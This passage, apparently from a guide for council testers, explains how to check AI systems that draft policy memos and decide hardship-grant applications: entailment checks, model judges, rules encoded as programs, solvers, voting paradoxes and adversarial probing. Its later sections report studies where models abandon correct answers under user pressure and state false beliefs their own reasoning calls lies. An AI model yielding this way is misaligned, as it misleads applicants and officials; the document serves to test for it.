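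Checking whether two texts entail each other works better for single sentences than for memos. Shrivastava and colleagues tried it on the crisis responses and found almost no equivalent pairs, because nearly every response contained some detail that the others lacked. They then required entailment in only one direction and no contradiction, but in most pairs neither response entailed or contradicted the other. The same would happen with two memos that both recommend extending the grant if one mentioned rents and the other food prices.

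Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, avoided much of this problem by comparing only the relevant sentences. They took 270 requests for advice about online security from real conversations and wrote a checklist of what a good answer to each should cover. Five models each answered every request ten times. Three of those models then extracted the sentences in each answer that addressed the checklist items, and an entailment program compared these sentences for all 45 pairs of runs. When the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand, entailment matched their judgement better than BERTScore or another similarity measure did.

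This is also the closest recent evidence on how consistent free-text advice is. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but had the lowest average quality, 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.67 for GPT 5.5. The commercial models (GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) sometimes contradicted themselves even on requests they usually answered well. They could search the web, so different search results may have caused some of these contradictions.

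A checklist for the student grant might include who should qualify, when the change should start, how much each student should get and who should pay. The comparison will miss any recommendation outside the checklist, such as closing the youth centre to fund the extension.

### Extracting the recommendation

A more direct approach is to reduce each memo to its action, condition and reason, and compare those. Suppose the council's system writes these two memos in answer to the same question:

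- **Memo 1:** "The council should extend the hardship grant to students from September, but only if the yearly cost stays under 200,000. Rising rents are forcing students to drop out."
- **Memo 2:** "Students are leaving their courses because they can't afford their rent. The hardship grant should cover them from September, but only if the university pays half the cost."

The tester decides on the fields before reading any memos, and then fills them in for each memo separately.

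| | Memo 1 | Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Extend the grant to students from September | Extend the grant to students from September |
| Condition | Yearly cost under 200,000 | University pays half the cost |
| Reason | Students can't afford rent and drop out | Students can't afford rent and drop out |

The memos recommend the same actions for the same reasons, but under different conditions. To find out whether the difference matters, the tester can work out what each memo recommends in every combination of circumstances.

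| Yearly cost | University pays half? | Memo 1 | Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Yes | Extend | Extend |
| 150,000 | No | Extend | Don't extend |
| 250,000 | Yes | Don't extend | Extend |
| 250,000 | No | Don't extend | Don't extend |

The memos conflict in two of the four situations. If the council knows the cost will be 150,000 and the university won't contribute, the memos give opposite advice. If it knows neither fact, the tester should record that the actions agree but the conditions differ.

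Different reasons for the same action can be consistent, since a policy can have several benefits. But if one memo claims that rents are rising and another that they are falling, at least one is wrong.

Once every memo has an action from a fixed list, the tester can measure disagreement with a formula that Shrivastava and colleagues devised for their entailment test:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n - |C_i|)}{n^2 - n}$$

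Here *n* is the number of memos and |*Cᵢ*| is the number that recommend the same action as memo *i*, including memo *i* itself. The result is the share of memo pairs that recommend different actions. If 12 of 20 memos recommend extending the grant, six recommend a pilot and two recommend no change, the result is 216/380, or about 57%.

The list of actions should include "not stated" and "recommends both", so that nobody has to guess what an unclear memo recommends. In Lee's study, the model that classified the exercise plans couldn't determine the intensity of resistance training in 10% to 25% of the plans for each of the four patients with medical conditions. In *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), models commenting on proposed American regulations argued both sides of the same point 18% of the time.

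If a model does the extraction, it can add variation of its own. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) measured this by having a model convert the same written advice into numbers five times. The typical variation in recommended spending was about a tenth as large as when the model also rewrote the advice each time, and for the share of savings to put into stocks it was about a quarter as large. A council can run the same check by extracting the action from one memo several times.

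Extraction is likely to be more reliable for facts stated in the memo than for matters of interpretation. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions eight times about one research paper. Similarity between runs averaged 0.75 for questions about which data and sources the paper used, and 0.66 across all questions. The extractor should quote the sentence that supports each field so an official can check the field quickly.

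### Model judges

Another model can judge whether two memos give the same advice. It can recognise that versions A and C agree despite their different wording, and it doesn't need a list of fields, but its verdicts can also be inconsistent.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, studied judges that assess the quality of answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the scores it gave two answers separately conflicted with its preference in a direct comparison for 23.32% of pairs. In 15.22% of the small groups of answers they checked, the judge's comparisons were inconsistent with each other, such as when it rated A equal to B and B equal to C, but preferred A to C.

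A five-point scale causes some of the conflicts between scores and comparisons because it discards information. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and gives another a 60% probability of 4 and a 40% probability of 3. Both get a 4 if the judge reports only its most likely score, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues therefore used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which reduced the conflicts to 14.89%.

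For direct comparisons, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and added up the probabilities:

| Verdict | A shown first | B shown first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B is better | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In this invented example, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Evaluators usually record a tie when the two orders give different verdicts, but here the totals slightly favour B. Methods of this kind reduced the share of groups with contradictory comparisons to 4.40%. The repair requires access to the judge's probabilities, and it makes the verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they are right.

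A judge that decides whether memos give the same advice can also be inconsistent. It may change its verdict when the order of the memos is reversed, or find that Memo 1 agrees with Memo 2 and Memo 2 with Memo 3, but not Memo 1 with Memo 3. Before relying on a judge, the tester should try it on pairs of memos already known to give the same or different advice.

| Control pair | Correct verdict on the advice |
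|---|---|
| A memo and an exact copy | Same |
| A memo and a paraphrase that an official has checked | Same |
| Two memos with the same action and conditions but different reasons | Same |
| "Extend the grant" and "do not extend the grant", with the rest unchanged | Opposite |
| A grant of 500 and a grant of 300, with the rest unchanged | Different amount |

The tester should show the judge each pair of recommendations in both orders. The tester should also count the pairs the judge wrongly matches separately from those it wrongly separates, because a judge that matches everything will make any system look consistent.

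The judge also needs testing on ordinary memos, which are messier than control pairs. Officials can label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester can compare their labels with the judge's. Spangher and colleagues did this for 52 pairs of claims, and the judge's labels agreed with the human ones 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance as in the earlier formula for cycles, was 0.80. With only 52 pairs, the judge's true reliability could be noticeably higher or lower.

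It is safer to use a judge from a different provider than the system under test. When Kim and colleagues had models score the security advice, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave its own answers the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave the highest scores to GPT 5.5. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores to reduce the bias toward a judge's own answers, but averaging can't remove an error that all three make.

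### Expert readers

Experts can notice things that automatic methods miss, such as when two differently worded conditions have the same effect under local law. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) compared expert ratings with automatic ones in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*. Their test, PubRec-Bench, gives a model evidence from reports on care homes, foster care and child protection, and asks it to write a recommendation. Experts in public policy rated 240 of GPT-4o's recommendations. No automatic measure correlated above 0.5 with the experts' ratings of how closely the recommendations matched those written by people. BERTScore tended to match the experts better than two of the three model judges did.

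However, agreement among the experts was fairly low. A reader may fill the gaps in a vague memo with what she would have recommended. Reading is also slow, and someone who reads 20 memos on the same question will probably start to confuse them.

Two officials can reduce these problems by independently filling in each memo's action, condition and reason, without knowing which memos belong to the same question family. If they disagree about what a memo recommends, the memo may be unclear. These disagreements are worth recording separately, because colleagues who receive the memo could act on it in different ways. In a large test, the officials' time is best spent on the control pairs, a random sample of the judge's verdicts, and every pair that appears to conflict.

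### What the policy benchmarks measure

A supplier may offer a good score on a policy benchmark as evidence that its system is reliable. Four recent benchmarks use realistic policy texts, but none measures consistency.

| Benchmark | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PubRec-Bench | Write a recommendation from evidence in a report | Quality, and closeness to recommendations written by people |
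| POLIS-Bench | Find and explain clauses, propose solutions, judge compliance | Accuracy, and similarity to a reference answer |
| DOCKET's benchmark | Comment on a proposed regulation | Agreement with comments from the public |
| RAND's benchmark | Judge claims against a policy report | Accuracy |

The RAND test comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). Models had to sort claims into six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish, for example, an unsupported claim from a partly inaccurate one. They got between 48% and 54% right. These scores don't show whether a model would put the same claim in the same category twice.

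On PubRec-Bench, experts rated GPT-4o's recommendations about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence, but only about 2.5 for closeness to the human recommendation. A recommendation can evidently be sensible without matching the one an expert wrote. In DOCKET's benchmark, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a real commenter's claim, and most models agreed least with labour unions. A model could lean this way on every run, which would make its advice consistent but one-sided.

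Testers can still reuse the material. With POLIS-Bench or the RAND claims, they can reword each question, check whether the model's answer stays the same, and use the answer key to check whether it is right. With PubRec-Bench, they can submit the same evidence several times and compare the recommended actions. They could also take Spangher and colleagues' judge, which labels two claims as the same or opposing, and apply it to a model's own comments from separate runs.

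## Testing whether decisions follow a written rule

A metamorphic relation specifies how two decisions must compare. When a rule is as explicit as the hardship grant's, a tester can also write it as a short program that computes the correct decision for any invented applicant. The test can then cover thousands of cases that no official has decided.

### Turning the rule into a program

As a formula, the council's rule is

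$$\text{approve} = (\text{income} < 1500) \land \big((\text{savings} < 6000) \lor (\text{days since homeless} \le 30)\big)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An applicant who has never been homeless fails the last condition.

Writing the formula exposes details that the text leaves open. The exemption covers people made homeless "in the last 30 days", which the formula treats as including the thirtieth day. The text also doesn't specify whether the council counts back from the date of the application or the date of the decision. The tester should ask the council about both points before generating any cases.

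For each limit, the tester picks values just below, at and just above it, then makes a case from every combination of values. Suppose the tester uses five incomes (700, 1,100, 1,499, 1,500 and 1,501), three amounts of savings (5,999, 6,000 and 6,001) and four housing histories (never homeless, or homeless for 29, 30 or 31 days). That makes 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 cases, of which the program approves 24. The two lowest incomes keep approvals and refusals roughly balanced, since without them the program would approve only 8 of 36.

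The system under test then receives each case in the form that officials will use, such as a completed application or a letter. A computer compares the system's decisions with the program's. The table lists how many of the 60 decisions a system would get wrong if it made a single mistake about the rule.

| Mistake | Wrong decisions out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Refuses everybody | 24 |
| Ignores the homelessness exemption | 12 |
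| Applies the exemption to the income limit too | 12 |
| Approves an income of exactly 1,500 | 8 |
| Approves savings of exactly 6,000 | 6 |
| Uses a savings limit of 5,000 | 6 |

A system with the wrong savings limit would still score 90%, so the tester needs to look at which cases failed. All six of that system's errors would involve applicants with savings of 5,999 and no recent homelessness, which points to the savings limit as the fault.

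A few thousand random cases are worth adding because they can reveal mistakes nobody thought to look for, but they can't replace the threshold cases. If savings vary evenly between 0 and 20,000, only about one random case in 20,000 has savings of exactly 6,000.

Real files are often incomplete, and the program can handle a missing fact by trying every possible value. If an applicant earns 1,600, the answer is no whatever her savings are, so the system should refuse her even if she left her savings blank. If the answer depends on the missing figure, the correct output is a request for it.

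### Checking the program

A mistake in the program makes correct decisions look like errors. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) looked for such mistakes in nine public benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules. One was *RuleArena* (2024), which covers airline baggage fees, American income tax and the transfer rules of professional basketball.

On *RuleArena*'s tax form, the taxpayer subtracts one line from another and enters zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key left out the second step. In one case it carried forward −1,090 instead of 0, so the key listed a $387 refund for someone who owed $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 answers. All three models that Xiao and Cai tested then scored higher on the same responses. The gap between Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 cases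 to four, enough to matter to someone choosing between them.

Checking a program's final answers may not reveal that it is wrong. In a tax case from *DeonticBench* (a benchmark described below), Alice supports her father Bob and can claim a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for him. The reference program counted Bob twice and left Alice out. It still produced the correct total of $4,000, but it would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependants.

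The code that compares answers can also fail. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars and rejected it. After Xiao and Cai repaired the scorer, including how it handled answers of zero, the number of accepted answers rose from eight or nine out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model. Their audit used models to help read the policies and involved no legal experts, so it may have missed other faults.

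An official who decides cases for the hardship grant should compare each line of the program with the clause it comes from, and work out a sample of cases by hand before seeing the program's answers. A second person can then write another version from the policy text alone, and a computer can run both versions on every generated case. Any disagreement means that one version is wrong or the text is ambiguous. Running the same program twice does not test whether it follows the policy. When Xiao and Cai reran the code behind a bankruptcy benchmark, it reproduced all the published answers, including those that contradicted the benchmark's later answers.

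A language model can draft the program, but the draft needs the same checks. For Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, researchers at Georgetown University asked GPT-4o to write code that decides whether applicants in Georgia must register for work under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-assistance scheme. The code from a simple prompt crashed because it used a variable for school attendance that it had never collected. Detailed instructions produced the best code, but it was still only partly correct.

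The researchers also tried having the model summarise the policy, turn the summary into an outline and turn the outline into code. This did worse than the detailed prompt because mistakes carried over from one step to the next. For instance, the outline exempted every carer, while the policy exempts only people who care for a young child or somebody incapacitated. Current models write much better code, but the researchers also had no test cases written by policy experts to check the code against, and that problem remains.

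### Words such as "reasonable"

Suppose the council also exempts applicants who cannot *reasonably* access their savings. One applicant's money is in a joint account that her former husband controls. Another would have to pay a small fee to withdraw hers early. The tester can't use a formula to decide which of them qualifies, but can still check the system in two parts.

In the first part, each file states whether the council has accepted that the applicant can't reasonably access her savings. The program treats this judgement like any other fact in the file when it works out the decision. This checks whether the system applies the exemption correctly.

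The second part tests the judgement itself. Several officials decide the same cases without consulting each other, and the tester treats their answer as correct when they all agree. Otherwise, as with the applicant on a friend's sofa, the tester should check only that rewording the case doesn't change the answer. If the officials disagree on most cases, the council probably needs to write guidance before it automates anything.

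### How well models apply longer rules

The hardship grant has two limits and one exemption, and most real schemes are far more complicated. When *RuleArena* appeared in December 2024, the strongest models it tested, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, could hardly solve its most difficult problems. They had trouble combining several rules and made mistakes when problems included irrelevant details. Newer models do much better. With the corrected tax answers, Xiao and Cai's results were 87% for OpenAI's GPT6 Luna, 75% for Haiku 5.5 and 73% for Gemma 4 31B.

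*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, with a hard subset for each area. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on the 35 hard tax calculations, at 44.4%. Because these cases were chosen for their difficulty, the figure doesn't indicate how often a model gets an ordinary tax case wrong.

The error analysis is more useful to a tester. It covers the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, and compares the programs the models wrote with reference programs. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 90% of the failures. Most of the baggage failures were calculation errors. In the tax calculations, the most common error was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, such as an incorrect filing status. A council can sort its own system's errors in the same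 way, since each kind needs a different repair. For example, a form with separate fields may prevent wrong facts, but it won't help a system that applies the wrong rule.

Small changes in how a model receives the task can change these scores greatly. On the hard baggage cases, GPT-5.2 scored 77.9% when its prompt included worked examples and 2.5% when it didn't. In a follow-up paper, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models the tax statute as a file to search, instead of putting the whole text in the prompt as earlier tests had. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, while the score of Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller model that anyone can download, fell from 34% to 11%. A council that adds document search to its system should therefore run the generated cases again, because its decisions may not improve.

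A model also needs the current text of the rule. The Georgetown researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a table of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From its training alone, the model got none of the income and asset limits right, but it did well on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. When the researchers supplied passages from the state manuals, it got almost every value right. One of the values it got wrong was how long Georgia approves a household for, and the relevant passage was missing from the documents.

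Supplying the manuals did not make the answers complete. In another of the Digital Government Hub experiments, two reviewers rated answers about SNAP in six states. Average accuracy was above 4 out of 5 in every state, but average completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. An answer that leaves out an exemption can mislead an applicant even if every sentence in it is true, so each exemption needs test cases whose outcome depends on it.

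In *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, Ponak describes a pilot with 30 SNAP questions whose answers experts had validated. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, got about 40% right without access to the policy documents. The small models did well on basic income limits and badly on recent changes, such as the work rules that a 2025 law rewrote. Under the new rules, the general work requirement ends at 60, but a separate time limit on benefits for adults without dependants applies through age 64. Models confused the two. Thirty questions are too few to measure accuracy closely, and the result applies more to chatbots that people question directly than to systems that have the policy manual.

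The tester can check whether a system uses the text it is given by changing that text. For the hardship grant, the tester would change the savings limit to 6,500 in a copy of the rules, make the same change in the program, and generate new cases. If the system still refuses an applicant with savings of 6,200, it is relying on something other than the text, perhaps an old version of the rules in its stored documents.

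### Leaving the rule to a solver

If a program can apply the rule in a test, it can also apply it to real cases. Nair, Lipka and Daly built a system that works this way, described in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, an IBM paper from August 2026.

A language model first translates the policy into a logic program and lists the facts the program needs, which happens only once per policy. For each new case, a second model reads the application and fills in that list without seeing the policy. A solver, ordinary software that works out what follows from rules and facts, then produces the decision. For the hardship grant, the model might extract an income of 1,400, savings of 7,000 and homelessness ten days ago, and the solver would return "approve". The solver always gives the same result for the same facts, so once the policy is encoded, any variation must come from the extraction.

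Nair and colleagues compared this with the usual method of putting the whole policy in the prompt. They used the three areas of *RuleArena* and a fourth set of cases, where the system judged whether workplace messages complied with a human resources (HR) policy. They also had a model rewrite every case in six ways, such as paraphrasing it, adding distracting details or using a frustrated tone. Robustness is the share of these rewritten cases that the system got right. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS 120B, with no worked examples in the prompt.

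| Area | Policy in prompt: accuracy | Policy in prompt: robustness | With solver: accuracy | With solver: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Income tax | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Basketball transfers | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| HR policy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The airline result is impressive, but the comparison slightly favored the solver. The airline's rules don't specify which of a passenger's bags get the free allowance, and the choice affects the price. In one case that Xiao and Cai traced, the total was $1,019 under one allocation and $949 under another. Nair and colleagues set the solver to choose the cheapest allocation, which the answer key also uses. The models working without the solver had no instruction about which allocation to use, because the benchmark's prompt doesn't include one, and this probably accounts for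 part of the gap.

On income tax, the solver's accuracy was 0.31 with all four models, even though one was much smaller than the others. If the models had been misreading the cases, the weaker ones should have done worse. The more likely cause is something all four had in common, such as gaps in the translated tax rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translation was incomplete in some areas. The faulty answer key affected 27 of the 300 cases, so it can explain only a little of the shortfall. The tax system was usually wrong, but it was robust to rewording, with nearly the same accuracy on rewritten cases as on the originals.

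Using a better model may help more than adding a solver. With the rules in the prompt, the models Xiao and Cai tested on the same tax problems got between 65% and 80% right, even under the original answer key. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the low scores in the table's first two columns are partly due to older models.

On the HR policy, the solver made no real difference with any of the four models. The rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The difficulty lies in deciding whether a message describes a breach, and the model does this before the solver receives the facts. One message reminded staff that vaping before meetings was against the rules. With the smallest model, the system classed this reminder as a violation, apparently because the model reacted to the mention of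 vaping.

Baggage fees depend on objective criteria such as weight and destination, which a model can copy from the file and a program can apply. The HR policy depends on subjective criteria, so the model has to make a judgement, which a solver can't improve. The tax result shows that even objective rules need a complete and correct encoding. Most schemes contain both kinds of criteria, so a council could let a program apply the income and savings limits and have an official decide what is "reasonable".

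*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested letting fixed rules override a model's decisions on 600 policy tasks. Accuracy rose by 59 percentage points on detecting conflicts between policies, where the correct answer was always to send the case for review. It fell by 23 points on classifying risks, which takes more judgement. Overall, the rules corrected 181 wrong decisions and changed 137 correct ones to wrong ones. The policies were short texts made up for the study or simplified from real ones, and a single expert supplied the answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a real scheme.

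A system that uses a solver is easier to test in one respect, because the tester can compare the facts it extracted with the facts of the invented case. In one tax case, the smallest model copied receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the final tax was wrong by $1,956. Someone who saw only the final figure might have looked for the fault in the tax rules.

### Testing the stated reasons

A system may make the right decision but give the wrong reason for it. Xiao and Cai found a response from Haiku 5.5 that matched the faulty tax key only because further miscalculations cancelled out. Reasons matter to a public body because applicants use them to decide whether to appeal, and officials use them to check the decision.

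The tester can check the reason given for a decision by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1,400 and savings of 7,000 and has never been homeless. The system refuses her, and the stated reason is that her savings are too high. If the tester lowers her savings to 5,000 and changes nothing else, the system should approve her. If it still refuses, something other than her savings caused the first refusal. The tester should also change facts that the explanation doesn't mention, such as her occupation, and confirm that the system still refuses her.

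Some decisions have more than one sufficient reason. If the applicant's income were 1,600, she would fail both limits, and lowering her savings would correctly leave the decision unchanged. An explanation that mentioned only her savings would be true but incomplete, since she might spend some of them and apply again before learning about the income limit. The program can identify these cases in advance by changing each fact separately and recording whether the decision changes. The tester can then require the explanation to mention both limits when an applicant fails both.

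The same check works on intermediate steps, such as a summary of the file that another program has prepared. Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 questions about how much of a couple's property creditors could take, along with partial calculations from the benchmark, some of which were too low. Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the benchmark's figures, 68 with corrected figures and all 69 with no figures. The other two models' results changed little when the figures were corrected, so they seem to have relied on them less. Officials who supply a system with calculations need to know how much it relies on them, because a model like Haiku may pass on their mistakes.

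Changing a fact may weaken the case for a recommendation without reversing it. If the system recommends extending the grant to students "because dropouts are rising", the tester can change the briefing so that dropouts are falling, and run both versions many times. If the share of runs that recommend the extension falls from 90% to 40%, the trend evidently mattered. If the share stays at 90% and the memos cite a different benefit each time, officials shouldn't treat the stated reason as the basis for the advice.

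### Contradictions from majority voting

Developers often run a system several times and take the majority answer. The majority answers to connected questions can contradict each other even when each run is consistent, much as a vote over consistent rankings can produce a cycle.

Suppose a scheme pays residents who are in need, and the system assesses the same applicant three times.

| | In need? | Resident? | Eligible? |
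|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run applies the rule correctly to the facts it found. But the majority result is that she is in need, is a resident and is not eligible, which contradicts the rule. If the council sent her these findings, she would have good grounds to appeal.

Legal scholars know the problem from courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives the standard example, in which most judges find that a contract was valid and most find that the defendant broke it, yet most find him not liable. The paper traces the modern discussion to Kornhauser and Sager, who described this "doctrinal paradox" in 1986, and to List and Pettit, who gave the general problem, called the discursive dilemma, its first mathematical treatment in 2002.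 *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) credits the paradox with starting the field of judgement aggregation, which studies how to combine people's answers to connected questions.

With three runs, the contradiction appears when exactly two find need, exactly two find residence, and only one finds both. If each run finds need with probability *p* and residence with probability *q*, independently, the chance of this is

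$$6\,p^2(1-p)\,q^2(1-q)$$

The result is about 13% when both probabilities are 0.7 and 4% when both are 0.9. The problem is therefore more common in doubtful cases, which are also where developers most want a vote.

The council can avoid it in two simple ways, and *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes the choice between them as a dilemma. The council can vote on each fact and have a program apply the rule to the results, which would approve this applicant. Or it can vote on eligibility alone, which would refuse her.

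Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each run gets each fact right 70% of the time, independently. An applicant who is both in need and resident would get the correct decision about 61% of the time if the runs vote on the facts, and 49% if they vote on eligibility. For someone in need who is not a resident, the figures are 83% and 89%. With voting on the facts, the council is less likely to turn away people who are entitled to the money, but it also pays a few more who aren't. The findings also fit the decision, so this method is the better choice where the council has to give reasons.

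A third option is to use the complete set of answers that occurs most often, since each run's own answers are consistent. Here all three runs differ, so no set is the most common, and the council should send the case to an official. Whichever method the council adopts, the tester should run the generated cases with voting switched on, because tests of single runs can't reveal contradictions that the vote creates.

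## Searching for inputs that break consistency

Some people who use or write to a council's system will want a particular answer, and a few will keep trying until they get it. *Adversarial probing* is a search for inputs that make a system break a requirement.

To estimate how often a system fails, a tester samples cases that resemble its real work. In adversarial probing, the tester looks for the worst case and uses each result to choose the next attempt. Three failures in 2,000 such attempts show only that the system can fail in these ways. They don't imply a failure rate of 0.15%, because the attempts don't resemble the council's ordinary files. The failures matter even if ordinary applicants would almost never trigger them by accident, because someone who discovers one can use it every time and tell others.

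### From a motive to a test case

The tester starts by listing who might try to influence the system's output, what they want and which part of the input they control. An applicant wants the grant and controls her form, her letter and her attachments. A lobbyist can't change the grant files but can respond to the council's consultation on the student question. An official who already favours one option controls the question, and can argue with the system or ask again until he gets the answer he wants. These people needn't be dishonest. A desperate applicant may write much the same letter as a manipulative one, and on the same facts both should get the same decision.

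Before searching, the tester writes down what must not change. For an applicant, the rule determines this, because only income, savings and recent homelessness may affect the decision. For the student question, officials have to decide. For example, a consultation response may add an argument to the memo but shouldn't be able to remove other people's.

Caseworkers should search by hand first, because they know what applicants try. Increasing the pressure in steps helps. SycEval, an earlier test described in *FIGS* (2026), has four levels: plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. Each level adds something to the previous one, so the tester can see which addition changed the answer.

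A program can then vary the input that has been most effective so far. If one version of a letter turns one refusal in 20 into an approval and another turns four in 20, the program varies the second version next. Zheng and colleagues describe language-model agents that run such a loop themselves by generating tests, running them, checking the results and refining the next attempt.

An automated search will also find inputs that fail only by chance. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer 2% of the time regardless of wording, and the program tries 200 letters five times each. The chance that at least one letter fails two or more times is slightly more than 50%, and that letter would appear to have a failure rate of at least 40%. The tester should therefore rerun each suspect input many times and judge it only by the new runs.

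The next step is to reduce each failure to its smallest cause. A letter that causes a failure may contain a sad story, a claim to know a councillor, a wrong figure and three irrelevant attachments. The tester removes one element, runs the shorter letter several times, and leaves that element out if the failure persists. When removing any remaining element would make the failure disappear, the remaining elements are the cause. If only the wrong figure is left, the council needs to fix how the system reads documents, but that fix would not address a failure caused by the sad story.

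The tester adds the reduced case and a few variants to the test set and reruns them whenever the system changes. These cases need a label so that nobody counts them as part of a random sample.

### Misleading and irrelevant context

An applicant's file may contain irrelevant or misleading material. Nair and colleagues rewrote their rule-based cases in six ways, including by adding each of these kinds of material. When the prompt contained the airline's policy and one worked example, GPT-OSS 120B got 37% of the original baggage cases right and 17% of the rewritten ones. The researchers pooled all six kinds of change, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from misleading context. A council should record the results for each kind separately.

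The bankruptcy questions discussed earlier provide clearer evidence, because faulty partial calculations misled Haiku 5.5 on questions it answered correctly without them.

For the hardship grant, the tester could add a covering letter that gives the wrong savings limit, a leaflet from a neighbouring council's scheme, or a summary that contradicts the bank statement. The tester has to decide in advance which source should prevail. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gave models passages that contradicted the usual answer, and counted it as a failure if a model ignored the passage. A grant system should instead ignore an applicant's letter where it misstates the council's rules. The council's text should outrank the applicant's account of it, and the bank statement should outrank her summary. The system's standing instructions should include this order too, because otherwise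 the system is tested on a requirement nobody gave it.

### Pressure from a user who disagrees

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it in four commercial models over long conversations. Each conversation began with a question that assumed something false or relied on a stereotype. Another model then played a user who was sure of the mistaken belief, never conceded, and answered each reply with a new one-sentence argument. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model under test stated the mistaken belief as a general truth. The table gives the share of 100 questions of each type on which the model did so.

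| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-belief figures include two to eight questions per model on which even the model's first reply didn't give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every conversation, including its own, although a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few applicants will argue for 25 turns, but an official with a strong preference might.

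The model's written reasoning often still contained the correct answer. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro eventually agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although its reasoning described this as a lie. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. A council that can see the reasoning should therefore compare it with the final answer.

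Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a weakening of the model's position, which occurred in 44.3% of the turns that used one. Applications for a hardship grant are full of sincere emotional content, so emotional appeals deserve their own tests.

Much milder pressure can also change answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and 15% to 34% when the user made a false claim.

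Some of those changes may be improvements. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) counted both improvements and mistakes in four small models that anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then expressed doubt without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut the replies off after 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. Testers should therefore let the system reply at its normal length.

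Whether doubt helps overall depends on how accurate the system was to begin with:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Here *a* is the starting accuracy, *c* is the share of wrong answers the system corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. The result is positive only if *a* is below the break-even point, *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B on these questions. A more accurate system has more right answers to abandon, so a grant system with the same two rates that started at 95% would lose almost 11 points. The rates vary with the task. On an easier set of questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and the break-even point was 93%.

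The tester should compare the model's decisions and ignore how polite its replies are. Another of the models, OLMo 2 7B, opened 80% of its replies with a concession but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a warm or polite reply is sycophantic only if the model also gives up its independent judgement.

### Separating improper yielding from proper revision

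A system should change its answer when the user supplies a relevant new fact. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as moving further toward the user's belief than the evidence justifies. An official's unexplained disagreement is weak evidence about whether an applicant qualifies, while a dated letter from a homeless hostel is strong evidence.

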